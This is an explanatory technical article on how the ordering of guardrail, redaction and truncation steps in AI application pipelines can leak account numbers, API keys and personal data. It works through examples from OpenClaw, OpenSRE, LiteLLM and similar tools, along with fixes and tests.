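# How the order of filtering, truncation and redaction steps causes leaks in AI pipelines

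## Why the order of steps matters

An AI product such as a chat assistant or a coding agent is a language model surrounded by ordinary software. That software collects the text that goes to the model, checks it, shortens it, removes private details, displays the answer and keeps a record. The sequence of steps that text passes through is the product's pipeline. Even if every step works as designed, the pipeline can leak a password or a card number because one step ran before another or worked on a different copy of the text. *Privacy Side Channels in Machine Learning Systems* (Debenedetti, Severi and colleagues, 2023) showed that the components around a model can leak far more private data than the model alone.

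Copies are a large part of the problem. Yashwant, Sharma and colleagues (2026) point out in *Redacting Personal Data* that a prompt goes to the model provider, into application logs and often into traces, the stored records of single runs that developers keep for debugging and monitoring. Each of these is a sink, a place where text ends up, and somebody has to protect and eventually delete the text stored there.

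### One request, step by step

Suppose a bank customer writes to a support assistant about a double charge and gives an account number, 44172290. A typical pipeline handles the message in ten steps.

1. Prompt assembly. The service joins the customer's message to its own instructions, the earlier conversation and any documents it has looked up. The joined text is the prompt.
2. Decoding. Some of that text arrives in an encoded form, as web addresses often do, and this step turns it back into ordinary characters. Normalisation, which converts different encodings or spellings of the same text into one standard form, often happens here too.
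3. Input check. A guardrail examines the prompt. A guardrail is a step outside the model that inspects text and allows, blocks or rewrites it. Some are lists of patterns. Others are guard models: trained classifiers, usually much smaller than the model they protect.
4. Tokenisation. The software splits the prompt into tokens, the units (often pieces of words) that the model reads. A prompt with too many tokens may lose a part here.
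5. Model. The model processes the tokens and generates an answer: "Refund to account 44172290 approved".
6. Output check. A second guardrail examines the answer, for instance for financial advice that the bank does not want to give.
7. Redaction. A rule replaces each sensitive passage with a marker, so that the number becomes [ACCT].
8. Truncation. The service cuts the answer to a maximum length, here because a phone notification has room for 24 characters.
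9. Display. The customer's phone shows the result.
10. Logging. The service writes the prompt and the answer to a log or a trace store.

Products arrange these steps in different ways. *Comprehensive Guardrail run sequence*, from the data-platform company Cloudera, gives a fixed order for input: a keyword filter, masking of personal data, checks written by the customer, two "judges" for tool results and user messages, and then the model. Because masking comes before the judges, they can't base a decision on the personal data it removed. AWS's *How Amazon Bedrock Guardrails works* describes a simpler sequence, in which the service evaluates the input against all policies in parallel, then evaluates the response, and finally blocks it, masks it or returns it unchanged. NVIDIA's NeMo Guardrails library, documented in *Guardrail Types*, adds separate checks for retrieved documents and for calls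 to outside tools.

Yashwant and colleagues put the redactor directly after prompt assembly, and they advise redacting before the model call, not only before logging. This way the provider, the logs and the trace store receive the same placeholder text, and the service can restore the real values afterwards if its output needs them.

### When two steps can change places

Some steps can trade places without any consequence. Steps f and g are safe to swap if

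f(g(x)) = g(f(x)) for every text x.

Converting an English text to lower case and deleting its spaces pass this test, since the result is the same either way. Redaction and truncation fail it. Let the redaction rule replace any run of exactly eight digits with [ACCT], and let truncation keep the first 24 characters of the answer about the refund:

- Redact, then truncate: `Refund to account [ACCT]`
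- Truncate, then redact: `Refund to account 441722`

In the second order, truncation runs first and leaves only six digits of the account number. The redaction rule needs eight digits, so the redaction step runs without an error and changes nothing. Anyone who reads the notification has only a hundred possible account numbers to try.

A failed swap test does not always mean a leak. With a limit of 26 characters, truncating first keeps the whole number, and redaction then removes it. Redacting first produces the same text plus a space and the letter "a", so the results differ, but neither contains any digits of the number. With a limit of 22, redacting first leaves the broken marker `[ACC`, which is ugly but harmless. The test identifies the pairs of steps whose order somebody has to choose deliberately.

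The order of two steps can matter for some texts and not for others. *CDR-Bench* (2026), a benchmark of data-cleaning recipes, calls a group of recipes order-sensitive for a given text if running the same operations in a different order changes the outcome. It distinguishes mappers, which rewrite text, from filters, which decide whether to keep or drop it. In its example, a text-length filter keeps a document if it runs before redaction but drops it if it runs afterwards, because redaction has shortened the text. When testing swapped operations, *CDR-Bench* kept only the texts for which the two orders gave different outcomes. Developers rarely select their test cases this way. Any test answer in which the account number ends before the truncation limit, or starts after it, will pass in either order and hide the mistake.

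Two guardrails can also fail the swap test. Suppose one masks card numbers and another blocks any message that contains one. If masking runs first, the message gets through in masked form, but if blocking runs first, it is stopped. LiteLLM is a gateway that passes requests to many model providers, and its *Guardrails* documentation page mentions this conflict. The page adds that editing a guardrail, even just its description, "no longer reorders guardrail execution", so such an edit could previously change which rule took effect.

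It is tempting to truncate first because a redactor then has less text to scan. The saving is usually small. Yashwant and colleagues measured a median of 13.48 milliseconds for their recommended redactor on synthetic résumés of about 523 characters, and they estimate around 135 milliseconds for a text ten times as long. The median model call in their comparison took 9,120 milliseconds. (A tool that returns many megabytes of output would be a different matter, and their measurements do not cover it.)

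*CDR-Bench* also gives a reason to fix the order of steps in code, which runs them in the same order every time, rather than in an instruction to a model. Its main experiment had language models of early 2026 carry out the recipes themselves, with their reasoning modes switched off where possible. Under a direct instruction, the best model got every tested order right in 4.9% of the groups that swapped rewriting steps, and the best result for groups that moved a filter was 18.7%. These rates are low partly because the scoring counts a formatting slip as a failure. Switching reasoning on also raised one model's success on individual moved-filter tasks by almost 20 percentage points.

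### Clean cuts

Truncation throws part of the text away. Other steps split a text and keep both parts: a streamed answer arrives piece by piece, and a long document may go through a redactor one section at a time. Here the relevant property is that of a clean cut, a place where text can be split so that redacting the two parts separately gives the same result as redacting the whole. If a is the text before the cut, b the text after it, and + joins two texts, the cut is clean when

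redact(a) + redact(b) = redact(a + b).

If the bank's answer is split after "account ", the equation holds because the first part contains nothing to redact and the second contains the whole number. If it is split after "4417", neither part has eight digits in a row, so the redactor leaves both unchanged, and joining them afterwards restores the full account number.

Cutting a text between two words before redacting it can still cause a leak, depending on the redaction rules. One of the patterns that Yashwant and colleagues use masks a date only if a birth-date label such as "DOB" stands directly before it, which leaves the years of a person's jobs readable. If the text is cut between "DOB:" and the date, the date is exposed because the second part no longer contains the label. Numbered markers cause a milder failure. Their redactor calls the first person in a text [PERSON_1] and the next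 [PERSON_2]. If it runs separately on each half, two different people can both become [PERSON_1]. No names leak, but the result differs from redacting the whole text before cutting it, and the model can no longer tell the two people apart.

The theory behind this predates the products. In *Split-Correctness in Information Extraction*, Doleschal, Kimelfeld and colleagues (2018) studied when a program that finds passages in a text, such as names or phone numbers, can run on separate segments without changing its results. They call a program self-splittable by a way of splitting if, for every document, running it on each segment and combining the results gives the same output as running it on the whole document. For example, a name finder that never looks beyond a sentence is self-splittable by sentences. In their second example, a program looks for an email address and a phone number with at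 most three words between them, and the splitter produces overlapping windows of N words. The longest possible match is five words long, counting the address and the number as one word each, so the program is self-splittable exactly when N is five or more.

This is a stronger property than a clean cut, which concerns one place in one text. Software can also check it in advance. For patterns written as general regular expressions, Doleschal and colleagues prove that deciding whether the property holds is PSPACE-complete, so no efficient general method is known. For a restricted class of patterns and segments that do not overlap, they give a polynomial-time method. One use they propose is a debugging tool that warns a developer when a pattern reaches across a boundary where the rest of the system splits its text.

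### Three kinds of fault

Leaks of this sort come about in three ways, which differ in what a developer has to look for.

In a wrong-order fault, one step undoes another's work or removes evidence that another step needs. The truncated account number is one example. OpenAI's *Quickstart* for its Guardrails library warns of another in multi-turn chat. If the application adds a user's message to the conversation history before checking it, a blocked message stays in the history, and the application sends it to the model again on every later turn. Appending messages only after they pass the guardrails prevents this.

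In a wrong-coverage fault, some copy of the text takes a path with no check on it. In the bank's pipeline, this happens if step 10 logs the model's original answer and only the copy sent to the phone is redacted. Operators can also open such a path deliberately through configuration. LiteLLM has settings that exempt system messages or tool results from scanning, though the model still receives them in full, and another that limits a guardrail to streamed or to non-streamed requests. Operators may exempt system messages because some applications' long system prompts trigger strict filters even when the user's own words are harmless. An apparent gap may also be covered elsewhere. For example, Cloudera's output judge skips raw tool calls, but a separate tool-call judge checks them. Errors can also let text through unchecked. By default, OpenAI's library treats a guardrail that fails to run as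 one that found nothing, and the request continues, but a strict mode raises an exception instead.

Wrong timing means that the right check examines the right text but finishes after the text has been sent. OpenAI and LiteLLM both let developers choose when a check runs, which determines what it can still prevent.

| When the check runs | OpenAI's name | LiteLLM's name | What it can still prevent |
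|---|---|---|---|
| Before the model call | preflight | pre_call | The prompt reaching the provider |
| During the model call | input | during_call | The answer reaching the user, if the service waits for the check |
| After the model call | output | post_call | The answer reaching the user, if the service has held it back |
| After the whole request | none | logging_only | Nothing that the user or the provider already has |

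LiteLLM holds the answer until a during_call check ends, so the check can block the answer before the user sees it. But the check is too late to keep a card number in the prompt from the provider, because LiteLLM has already sent the prompt.

These faults can occur even when the model works correctly. In the bank example, the model gave a correct and useful answer, and two lines of ordinary code caused the leak. The same text with the same limit leaks the same way each time, whereas a model may disclose something on one run and refuse on the next. Developers can look for these faults without calling a model, and LiteLLM accepts a fixed mock answer for testing guardrails this way. Because the faults are in the pipeline's code, further training or a better prompt will not fix them.

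Changing the order of steps does not fix a weak detector. The pattern-only redactor that Yashwant and colleagues tested caught 800 of 900 personal details but missed all 100 names of people listed as references in the résumés, because an unknown name has no fixed format for a pattern to match.

### The same mistakes in older software

Security engineers catalogued ordering errors long before chat assistants existed. The Common Weakness Enumeration (CWE), the American non-profit MITRE's public list of software and hardware weaknesses, has included three relevant entries since 2006. The broadest, *CWE-179* ("Early Validation"), describes a product that "validates input before applying protection mechanisms that modify the input", which can let through "dangerous inputs that only arise after the modification".

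The other two are special cases. MITRE's *CWE-180*, "Validate Before Canonicalize", covers a product that "validates input before it is canonicalized" (the security term for normalised) and so misses "data that becomes invalid after the canonicalization step". Its sample code accepts a file path if it begins with "/safe_dir/". The path "/safe_dir/../" passes, but canonicalisation then resolves the two dots to the parent directory, which is outside the safe one. MITRE's *CWE-181*, "Validate Before Filter", covers a product that "validates data before it has been filtered" and so misses "data that becomes invalid after the filtering step". Its sample script rejects any directory name with two dots in a row, then deletes every tilde. The name ".~." passes the check, and deleting the tilde turns it into "..".

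All three belong under MITRE's *CWE-696*, "Incorrect Behavior Order", which also covers timing faults. One of its examples is a hardware register that accepts new data a cycle before the result of the access check is available. MITRE expects early validation errors to become more common as secure programming spreads, because they usually occur in the defences themselves. The same trend is plausible in AI pipelines, where ten steps form 45 pairs and each new guardrail adds a pair with every existing step.

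The three older entries apply only partly to AI products because they deal with hostile input entering a system, whereas many pipeline leaks involve a secret leaving it, with no attacker. MITRE advises developers to decode and canonicalise input before validating it. A developer who reads this as "make all changes first, check last" will truncate before redacting and leak the account number. Decoding has to come before the check because it exposes hidden content, but truncation has to come after redaction because it can remove the characters the rule needs to recognise the secret.

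## Cutting text before redacting it: OpenClaw's session history

OpenClaw is an open-source AI agent that people run on their own machines and talk to through chat apps such as Telegram, Slack and Discord. Its `sessions_history` tool lets the agent look up earlier conversations. Those messages become part of the model's prompt, so a key pasted into an earlier chat goes to the model provider again and can appear in a new answer.

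Old conversations can be very long, so OpenClaw's *Cap sessions_history payloads to prevent context overflow* (change 10000) limited the tool's output. It cut each text at 4,000 characters, removed bulky fields such as image data and usage statistics, and capped the whole result at 80 KB. It redacted nothing, so a key near the start of a message came out in full. This was a wrong-coverage fault because OpenClaw's logging code already had a redactor, but the tool's output never went through it.

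For a while, people who shouldn't have had access to that output could also request it. OSV's *GHSA-6hf3-mhgc-cm65* (2026), an entry in a database of open-source vulnerabilities, describes shared deployments in which the session tools "allowed broader session targeting than some operators intended". GitLab lists version 2026.2.15 as the fix.

OpenClaw's *fix(security): OC-07 redact session history credentials and enforce webhook secret*, change number 16928, added the missing redaction. OpenClaw (2026) lists it in the release notes for version 2026.2.22, dated 23 February. The tool had not redacted this text before, and the fix correctly placed redaction before the cut. But whoever wrote the fix was adding redaction to a function that already cut text, and could have put it after the cut instead.

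### The function after the fix

Each text that the tool cleans goes through one small function. In simplified form:

```
masked   = redact(text)
redacted = (masked is different from text)
if masked has at most 4000 characters: return masked
return the first 4000 characters of masked + "…(truncated)…"
```

The redactor searches the whole text. The second line sets a flag, which the tool passes to its caller as `contentRedacted`. The third line measures the length of the masked text, not the original. For example, a 4,030-character message containing a 51-character key shrinks to 3,990 characters because the mask is 11 characters long, so the function returns it uncut. Only texts that are still too long after masking reach the last line.

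The 80 KB cap comes after all of this and removes whole messages. If the list is still too big after that, the tool keeps only the last message, and if that message is also too big, the tool returns a one-line notice. Removing whole messages cannot cut a key in half, so for secrecy it doesn't matter whether the cap runs before or after redaction. Running it afterward does take some extra time, because the redactor also processes messages that the cap then removes.

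The fix covers less than the release note might suggest, because the function redacts only a message's main text, the model's recorded thinking and a field called `partialJson`. Strings in other fields pass through unredacted. For example, one of the project's older tests puts 200,000 letters into a field named `extra`, and only the byte cap stops them. Passwords can also get through in `partialJson`, which, as its name suggests, holds JSON that was still incomplete when OpenClaw stored it. The redactor's rule for JSON passwords needs the closing quotation mark. If an earlier step cut the text off in the middle of a password, the rule doesn't match it, even though redaction now runs before the 4,000-character cut.

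The tool also takes its redaction settings from the logging configuration, so an operator who turns off redaction for logs also turns it off for session history. Adding even one custom pattern replaces all sixteen default patterns.

### What the opposite order would leak

A 51-character key might consist of the prefix "sk-" and 48 secret characters. If the redaction rule looks for the prefix followed by at least 20 characters, it needs 23 characters to recognise a key. Truncation can cut the key at any of 50 places.

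Suppose the tool cuts the text before redacting it and keeps the start. If 23 or more characters of the key remain, the rule still matches and masks them. If 22 or fewer remain, the rule doesn't match, so 22 of the 50 cuts leave an unmasked fragment. The three shortest fragments contain only the prefix or part of it, while the longest contains 19 secret characters.

Keeping the end of the text is worse, though it is a natural choice for program output, where the error message usually comes last. Each of the 50 cuts removes at least the "s" of the prefix, so the redaction rule no longer matches the key. Three of the cuts fall in or directly after the prefix and leave all 48 secret characters, so anyone who knows how such keys begin can restore the full key.

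A redaction pattern that requires an exact length misses a key that has already been cut, whichever part is kept. Katta's *Redact API Keys and Tokens From LLM Payloads* presents a small Python library that matches OpenAI keys as "sk-" plus exactly 48 letters or digits, and GitHub tokens as "ghp_" plus exactly 36. A cut anywhere inside a key leaves fragments too short to match.

The table counts a fragment that the rule matches as fully masked, and treats all 50 cuts as equally likely.

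| Rule after the prefix | Part of the text kept | Cuts that defeat the rule | Most secret characters left | Average left |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| At least 20 characters | Start | 22 of 50 | 19 | 3.8 |
| At least 20 characters | End | 50 of 50 | 48 | 25.4 |
| Exactly 48 characters | Start | 50 of 50 | 47 | 22.6 |
| Exactly 48 characters | End | 50 of 50 | 48 | 25.4 |

The harm a fragment does depends on how many characters are missing. With 19 of 48 characters known, about 10^52 combinations of letters and digits remain, which is too many to guess, but with 47 known, only 62 remain.

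Rules that don't look for a prefix also have a minimum length. As a fallback, the Go code in *Redacting the secret you didn't know was in the string* masks any unbroken run of 41 or more letters and digits. It starts at 41 to avoid masking three common kinds of harmless identifier, which are 32, 36 and 40 characters long. If a tool truncates a 48-character secret with no recognisable prefix, 40 of the 47 possible cuts leave a piece too short for this rule to mask, whichever end the tool keeps.

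OpenClaw's own rules would leak very different amounts if text were cut before it was redacted. The rule for "sk-" keys needs only eight characters after the prefix to match, so 10 of the 50 cuts would defeat it, exposing at most seven secret characters. The mask deliberately shows that many anyway, since it keeps the first six characters of a key and the last four, and seven of those ten are secret. The rule for a 40-character GitHub token needs at least 20 characters after the prefix, so 23 of the 39 cuts would defeat it, exposing up to 19 of the 36 secret characters.

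Two other rules would do much worse, because they depend on text at the end of the secret. The rule for settings such as `DB_PASSWORD="..."` needs the closing quotation mark, so any cut before that mark exposes everything up to the cut. If the value has no quotation marks, the same rule masks even a single remaining character. The rule for private keys needs the line that closes the key block. A 2,048-bit RSA key, a common type, takes up about 1,700 characters, and its file format puts enough information in the first half to reconstruct the whole key, so a cut anywhere in the second half would expose the key.

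This also happens more often with longer secrets. If a 51-character key is placed at random in a text of 8,000 characters and only the first 4,000 are kept, about one text in 360 contains an unmatched fragment under the rule that needs 20 characters after the prefix. For the private key, it is about one in four.

### What the project's tests check

OpenClaw's fix came with two new tests. The first puts a key into a one-line message and checks that the key is gone from the output. Nothing is cut from that message, so the order of truncation and redaction doesn't affect the result.

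The second test checks the order of the steps. Its message is 420 copies of "safe text " (4,200 characters), followed by a space and a 23-character key. It passes only if the tool reports the content as both redacted and truncated. If someone swapped the steps, truncation would remove the key before the redactor ran, leaving nothing to redact, so the "redacted" flag would be false and the test would fail.

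However, the test can distinguish the two orders only by that flag. The key lies 200 characters beyond the limit, so both orders return the same 4,000 characters of harmless filler, which the test doesn't check. The flag may also seem slightly odd to a user, since it indicates a redaction when the output shows no mask. A later developer could mistake that for a bug, move redaction after the cut, and change the test to match.

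The two new tests would miss a more serious bug. The old function cut the variable `text`, while the fixed one cuts `sanitized`, the masked copy. If the fix had still cut `text`, the function would have masked each long message and set the flag to true, but returned the first 4,000 characters of the original. Every key in those characters would have leaked in full. Neither test would have caught this, because the short message takes a different branch and the long one has no key in the returned part.

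A test that places a key across the limit can also miss the bug, because OpenClaw's mask begins with the same six characters as the key. If six or fewer characters of the key fit before the limit, both orders again return identical text. If ten fit, redacting first returns `sk-987…987` and cutting first returns `sk-9876543`. It's safer to move the key one character at a time from well inside the limit to well outside it, comparing the returned text with the expected text at each position. Repeating this with a private key would test the rule that could leak the most.

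### Why engineers cut first, and how to do it safely

One good reason to cut text before redacting it is to save memory. *Prevent the Agent from storing raw SQL queries in memory* (kford-newrelic, 2021) describes a New Relic monitoring agent that keeps every full database query until the end of a trace and only then obscures or drops it. Some customers had huge numbers of large queries. Cutting the queries early would reduce both memory use and the amount of sensitive text held unredacted.

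Some redaction patterns are also slow. OpenClaw's private-key rule finds an opening line and then searches forward for a closing one. If a tool returns a file with 10,000 opening lines and no closing line, the software searches to the end of the file 10,000 times. In a project derived from OpenClaw, a version of the redactor runs its patterns through a safety check and replaces text with a function called `replacePatternBounded`. Judging by its name, the function probably limits how much text it checks against a pattern at once. If it processes text in pieces, the boundaries between them must not split a secret.

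The usual fix is to cut the text twice, first to the limit plus a margin and then, after redaction, to the limit itself. With a limit of 4,000 characters and keys of up to 51, the tool would redact the first 4,051 characters and then keep 4,000 characters of the result. A key that begins before the limit is then complete when the tool redacts it, and any key broken by the first cut lies in the margin.

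This simple version can still leak part of a key, because redaction shortens the text and uses up the margin. Suppose one complete key appears early in the text and its mask is 40 characters shorter than the key. Redaction then reduces the 4,051 characters to 4,011, and the second cut removes only the last 11. If the first cut left only the first 22 characters of a second key at the end of the text, one too few for the rule from the table to match, 11 of them stay in the output, and eight of those are secret. With two complete keys early in the text, redaction leaves fewer than 4,000 characters, so the second cut removes nothing and the whole fragment stays.

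The repair is to throw the margin away after redaction, whatever length the text has by then. With M as the length of the longest secret that the rules should catch:

```
head   = the first (4000 + M) characters of text
masked = redact(head)
if text was longer than head: remove the last M characters of masked
return the first 4000 characters of masked
```

If the first cut breaks a secret, the remaining piece is at the very end of `head` and is shorter than M, so the third line always removes it. The result may be somewhat shorter than 4,000 characters. When a tool keeps the end of a text instead, the margin and the removal both go at the front.

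M is hard to choose because rules of the form "at least 20 characters" set no maximum length. A 4,096-bit RSA private key takes up about 3,300 characters, so a margin of 4,000 would cover it. The redactor then reads 8,000 characters, which is still very little compared with a tool output of several megabytes. An alternative that takes less computation is to cut first and then delete everything after the last space. This removes an API key broken by the cut, because the key contains no spaces, but not a private key, which runs over many lines.

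A tool that has to keep the whole text can redact it in sections instead. LangWatch stores traces, and its *Secrets redaction* documentation describes scanning large payloads in slices while still catching a credential that crosses the boundary between two slices. A credential can also be split between chunks of a streamed answer, where the rest of the text does not exist yet.

### Length limits in logging and telemetry

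When truncation and redaction happen in a single function, a developer can see both steps together. Telemetry, the data that a running program sends to a monitoring service, often splits them between the client and the server. The application's client library may shorten long fields to save bandwidth, and the service may then redact what arrives, which is the wrong order. Whoever writes the server's redaction rules may not know that the client has a length limit.

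Confirmed incidents of this kind in AI products are hard to find. Several tools avoid the problem by redacting in the client. Grafana's *PII and secrets redaction* describes a library that removes secrets inside the application before it exports anything, and separate server checks for requests to the model. OpenClaw's *fix(security): redact sensitive data in OTEL log exports* does the same for OpenClaw's own telemetry, redacting log texts and error fields before they leave the program. Like the change to session history, it added a missing redaction step rather than reversing the order of existing steps.

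The function names in the coding-agent tool ralph-workflow show that redaction comes before truncation. `redact_secrets` runs four redaction steps on an error message and passes the result to `truncate_redacted`, which cuts it at 4,096 bytes. To swap the steps, a developer would have to call `truncate_redacted` on unredacted text. The cut also has an unrelated weakness. Because it counts bytes, the Rust program crashes if byte 4,096 falls in the middle of an accented letter or an emoji.

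The order of truncation and redaction doesn't matter when fields are redacted by name. AgentDbg, a debugging tool that stores traces locally, replaces the entire value of any field whose name contains a word such as "password", "token" or "api_key". It also cuts strings longer than 20,000 bytes. A password field ends up with the same marker whichever step runs first, because redaction depends only on the field's name. The rule therefore misses keys in the middle of a user's message, where people paste them, if the message is stored under a harmless field name such as "content".

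## Several redaction rules on one text: the OpenSRE overlap bug

To find a key in the middle of free text, a redactor has to search the text itself, usually with many rules. Two rules can match overlapping stretches, so the redactor needs a way to combine the matches.

OpenSRE is an open-source agent that investigates software outages. It analyses alerts from Slack, Grafana, Datadog and other tools (PyPI, 2026). These alerts can contain credentials, which OpenSRE can redact before sending the text to a model provider. Pull request 780, *fix(guardrails): redact union of overlapping spans, never leak sensitive bookends* (mayankbharati-ops, 2026), showed that when the matches of two rules overlapped, the redactor could leave both ends of the longer match in the text. The pull request, which includes a fix, dates from 23 April 2026, and OpenSRE had not merged it by the next day.

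### How the ends survived

The old redactor scanned the text with every rule, then worked through the matches from right to left:

```
sort the matches by start, last one first
cursor = length of the text
for each match:
    if it ends after the cursor: skip it
    replace it with its marker
    cursor = start of the match
```

Replacing a match usually changes the length of the text, so everything to its right moves. A match that reaches into that part no longer has correct positions. Skipping it avoids garbling the text, but any part of it that the earlier replacement didn't cover stays readable. This walk always handles the match that starts later first, so it skips a long match whenever a shorter one starts further inside it.

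The pull request contains three examples. Positions count from zero, and the end position is that of the first character after the match.

| Text | Shorter match | Longer match | What stayed in the text |
|---|---|---|---|
| `data super_secret_token_value end` | 11 to 23 | 5 to 29 | `super_` and `_value` |
| `config: api_key=AKIAIOSFODNN7EXAMPLE` | 16 to 36 | 8 to 36 | `api_key=` |
| `export aws_secret_access_key=` and a 40-character value | 29 to 49 | 7 to 69 | The label and the value's last 20 characters |

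In the "api_key" line, only a harmless label remains. The last example is more serious because half of a secret value remains. (The pull request calls this a 40-character tail, but positions 49 to 69 hold 20 characters, and 40 is the length of the whole value.) The example is also artificial, because the shorter rule looks for an AWS access key ID, which is "AKIA" followed by 16 capital letters or digits, and only about one in eight billion random 40-character base64 keys contains such a string.

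Other pairs of rules could cause a real leak much more easily. Suppose one rule masks database addresses and another masks email addresses, and the text contains this:

`postgres://app:h7Wq2!x9@db.example.com/prod`

The password is `h7Wq2!x9`. Many email patterns don't allow an exclamation mark, so the email rule matches `x9@db.example.com`. The old redactor would replace that part and skip the database match, leaving six of the password's eight characters visible. With the database rule alone, it would have masked the whole address. Adding a rule can weaken this kind of redactor. A developer can test for this by adding rules one at a time and checking that no hidden character becomes visible.

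Pull request 520 had already fixed part of the problem in OpenSRE by keeping the longest match when two matches started at the same character. Overlapping matches that started at different characters still failed.

### Merging the matches before replacing them

The fix first works out which stretches of text need masking, and only then changes anything:

```
sort the matches by start; for equal starts, longest first
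for each match, from left to right:
    if it starts before the current interval ends:
        extend the interval to the later of the two ends
        keep the rule name of the longest match so far
    otherwise: start a new interval
replace the intervals with markers, last one first
```

Sorting matters because the loop compares each match only with the latest interval. For example, matches at 0 to 10, 8 to 20 and 18 to 30 merge into one interval from 0 to 30 when processed in sorted order, even though the first and last don't touch. If the loop processed the middle match last, it would compare that match only with 18 to 30 and leave characters 10 to 17 visible.

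Taking the later end matters when one match contains another. In the AWS example, the loop starts with the interval 7 to 69 and then reaches the match at 29 to 49. If it used the end of the newest match, the interval would shrink to 7 to 49 and expose the same 20 characters as the old bug.

Replacing from right to left keeps the remaining positions valid. In the first example, a 15-character marker replaces 24 characters, so everything after it moves nine places to the left. A second secret at positions 40 to 50 would move to 31 to 41, and replacing positions 40 to 50 would then remove only its last character.

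The second sorting condition, longest first, now matters only for a rule that can match an empty string, because the merge finds the longest match anyway.

OpenSRE keeps matches separate if they touch without overlapping, and gives each its own marker. The redactor in *whogitit 0.2.0* merges touching matches as well as overlapping ones. Both methods hide the same characters, but OpenSRE's markers include the name of the rule that matched, so merging would lose one of the names.

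Merging overlapping matches also loses rule names, which is why the audit log still records every match. After the fix, the "api_key" line becomes `config: [REDACTED:generic_api_token]`. Searching that output for exposed AWS keys would find nothing, but the audit log has an entry for the AWS rule. The log could not have revealed the original bug, because OpenSRE writes the entries after scanning and before redacting. The old version therefore logged the longer match too, then skipped it during redaction.

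The redactor's 36 existing tests had not caught the fault. The pull request adds ten more, plus five that capture what OpenSRE would send to a model provider or pass on from its chat step. mayankbharati-ops also ran 29 full outage scenarios with real models, but none contained overlapping secrets, so those runs could only show that the fix broke nothing else.

Other products also resolve overlaps before replacing text. AI DLP Proxy, a tool that removes personal data from prompts, combines overlapping matches and replaces them starting from the end of the text, as the OpenSRE fix does. Bifrost, a gateway between applications and model providers, resolves overlaps "into a non-overlapping set before replacement", but that phrase could also describe keeping one match and dropping the other, which was OpenSRE's mistake.

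### Rules and redactors in sequence

Merging requires every rule to scan the original text, but many redactors run their rules one after another, each on the previous rule's output. If the rule for the shorter keyword runs first, the text becomes `data super_[REDACTED:short]_value end`. The longer keyword no longer appears, so the second rule finds nothing and the same fragments leak, even though every match position is correct. Running the rule for the longer keyword first fixes this example, but if two matches only partly overlap, either order can leave a fragment.

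The ready-made rules for Python agents described in Pydantic's *Input, Output & Tool Guardrails* run in a fixed order. The rule for IBANs (international bank account numbers) runs before the rule for card numbers so that the redactor doesn't label an account number as a card. The card rule matches 13 to 19 digits in any grouping if they pass a checksum, and some account numbers pass it by chance. If the card rule ran first, it could also mask part of an IBAN and leave a remainder that the IBAN rule wouldn't match.

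The same choice comes up when a redactor runs alongside other guardrails. Grafana suggests running the redactor first and then a model that judges the redacted text. In Pydantic's library, however, the redacted prompt replaces the original in the message history only if every check passes, so the original stays there if a later check blocks the prompt. Pydantic advises putting the redactor last when that matters, but the earlier checks then receive the secret, which makes this order a poor choice if one of them calls an outside service. For tools, stacked guardrails check the arguments from first to last and the result from last to first.

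Some outside guardrails return text they have already rewritten, while others return the positions of text for Bifrost to mask. Bifrost blocks any request or response that receives both kinds of result, because it has no safe way to merge them.

### Markers that survive a second pass

Text often goes through the same redactor twice, for example before the model call and again before logging. The redactor should then be idempotent, which means that a second pass changes nothing:

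redact(redact(x)) = redact(x) for every text x.

A redaction marker that contains the rule's name can match the rule again on a later pass. Suppose a rule called `token` masks the word "token". The first pass produces `[REDACTED:token]`, the second produces `[REDACTED:[REDACTED:token]]`, and each further pass adds another layer. No secret leaks, but the logs become harder to read and search.

DefenseClaw, Cisco's security software for AI agents, redacts repeatedly on purpose, in case some part of the program failed to. Cisco AI Defense's *Redaction* gives the marker as `<redacted len=42 sha=1a2b3c4d>`, which contains the hidden value's length and a short hash of it. The hash lets an analyst tell that two records contain the same value without seeing it. The functions that prepare text for storage or export recognise this format and return existing markers unchanged.

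Without that check, a second pass would treat the marker as a new 30-character secret and replace it with a marker that records length 30 and a different hash. The same value would then have different fingerprints in a database row redacted once and a webhook message redacted twice. The check has to cover the whole string, because checking only for `<redacted` at the start would let through any secret after it.

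DefenseClaw has separate functions for short-lived debugging output, where an operator can choose to reveal the original values. The functions for logs, databases and webhooks ignore that setting. Cisco AI Defense also documents a different switch that turns redaction off for all of these sinks.

### Placeholders that have to become names again

Some redaction has to be reversible. LiteLLM uses Presidio, Microsoft's detector for personal data, to find names. In one LiteLLM example, the model receives "my name is [PERSON]" and answers "Hey [PERSON], nice to meet you!", and the gateway then shows the user "Hey Jane Doe, nice to meet you!". To restore the name, the gateway needs a table that links each placeholder to its original value, and the model has to return the placeholder intact.

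In March 2026 a contributor proposed several repairs to this process. The broadest is firestaerter3's pull request 24291, *fix(presidio): PII token round-trip masking/unmasking*, which was still open on 22 March. It lists six causes of failed restoration. One is that LiteLLM used positions from the masked text to read values from the original, an error much like the one that right-to-left replacement prevents.

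Masking turns `Li Wei, 555-0142` into `<PERSON>, <PHONE_NUMBER>`, with the placeholders at positions 0 to 8 and 10 to 24. Reading those positions in the original text gives "Li Wei, " for the name and "5-0142" for the phone number. The table then contains wrong values, so even an intact placeholder turns into a broken phone number. CodSpeed's *fix(presidio): use correct text positions in anonymize_text*, a performance report, lists a separate fix for this error as merged.

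The model may also drop a placeholder's angle brackets or reach its output limit halfway through one. An exact search then finds nothing, and the user sees all or part of the placeholder. Pull request 24291 adds a search for placeholders without brackets and keeps the existing search for a placeholder cut off at the end of the answer. But a fragment as short as `<PERSON_` could refer to anyone in the prompt, so guessing could insert the wrong person's name.

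A damaged placeholder exposes nothing by itself, unlike the truncated keys in OpenClaw's session history, but the table of stored values can leak data. An early version of pull request 24291 kept the values from all requests in one shared table, and the automated code reviewer Greptile warned that one request could receive another's data. firestaerter3 then gave each request its own table.

Streaming can also break a placeholder by splitting it across chunks. An earlier pull request, firestaerter3's *fix(presidio): handle Anthropic native SSE bytes in streaming unmask hook* (number 22882), handled this by collecting the whole answer, restoring the values and sending all the text at once. firestaerter3 called the resulting loss of live streaming unavoidable. The later version avoids this loss by holding back only the text from the last "<" onwards, up to a maximum length. This doesn't help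 if the model has dropped the brackets from a split placeholder, because there is no "<" to look for. firestaerter3 closed number 22882 unmerged in favour of a broader request.

### When to restore the real values

The right moment for restoration depends on where the text is going.

| Sink | What it should receive | When to restore |
|---|---|---|
| Log, trace store or outside monitoring service | Placeholders | Never, so the copy has to be taken before restoration |
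| Outside service that checks the answer | Placeholders | After the check |
| User's screen | Real values | After output redaction, before truncation |
| Tool that acts on the value | Real values | Before the check on the tool's arguments |

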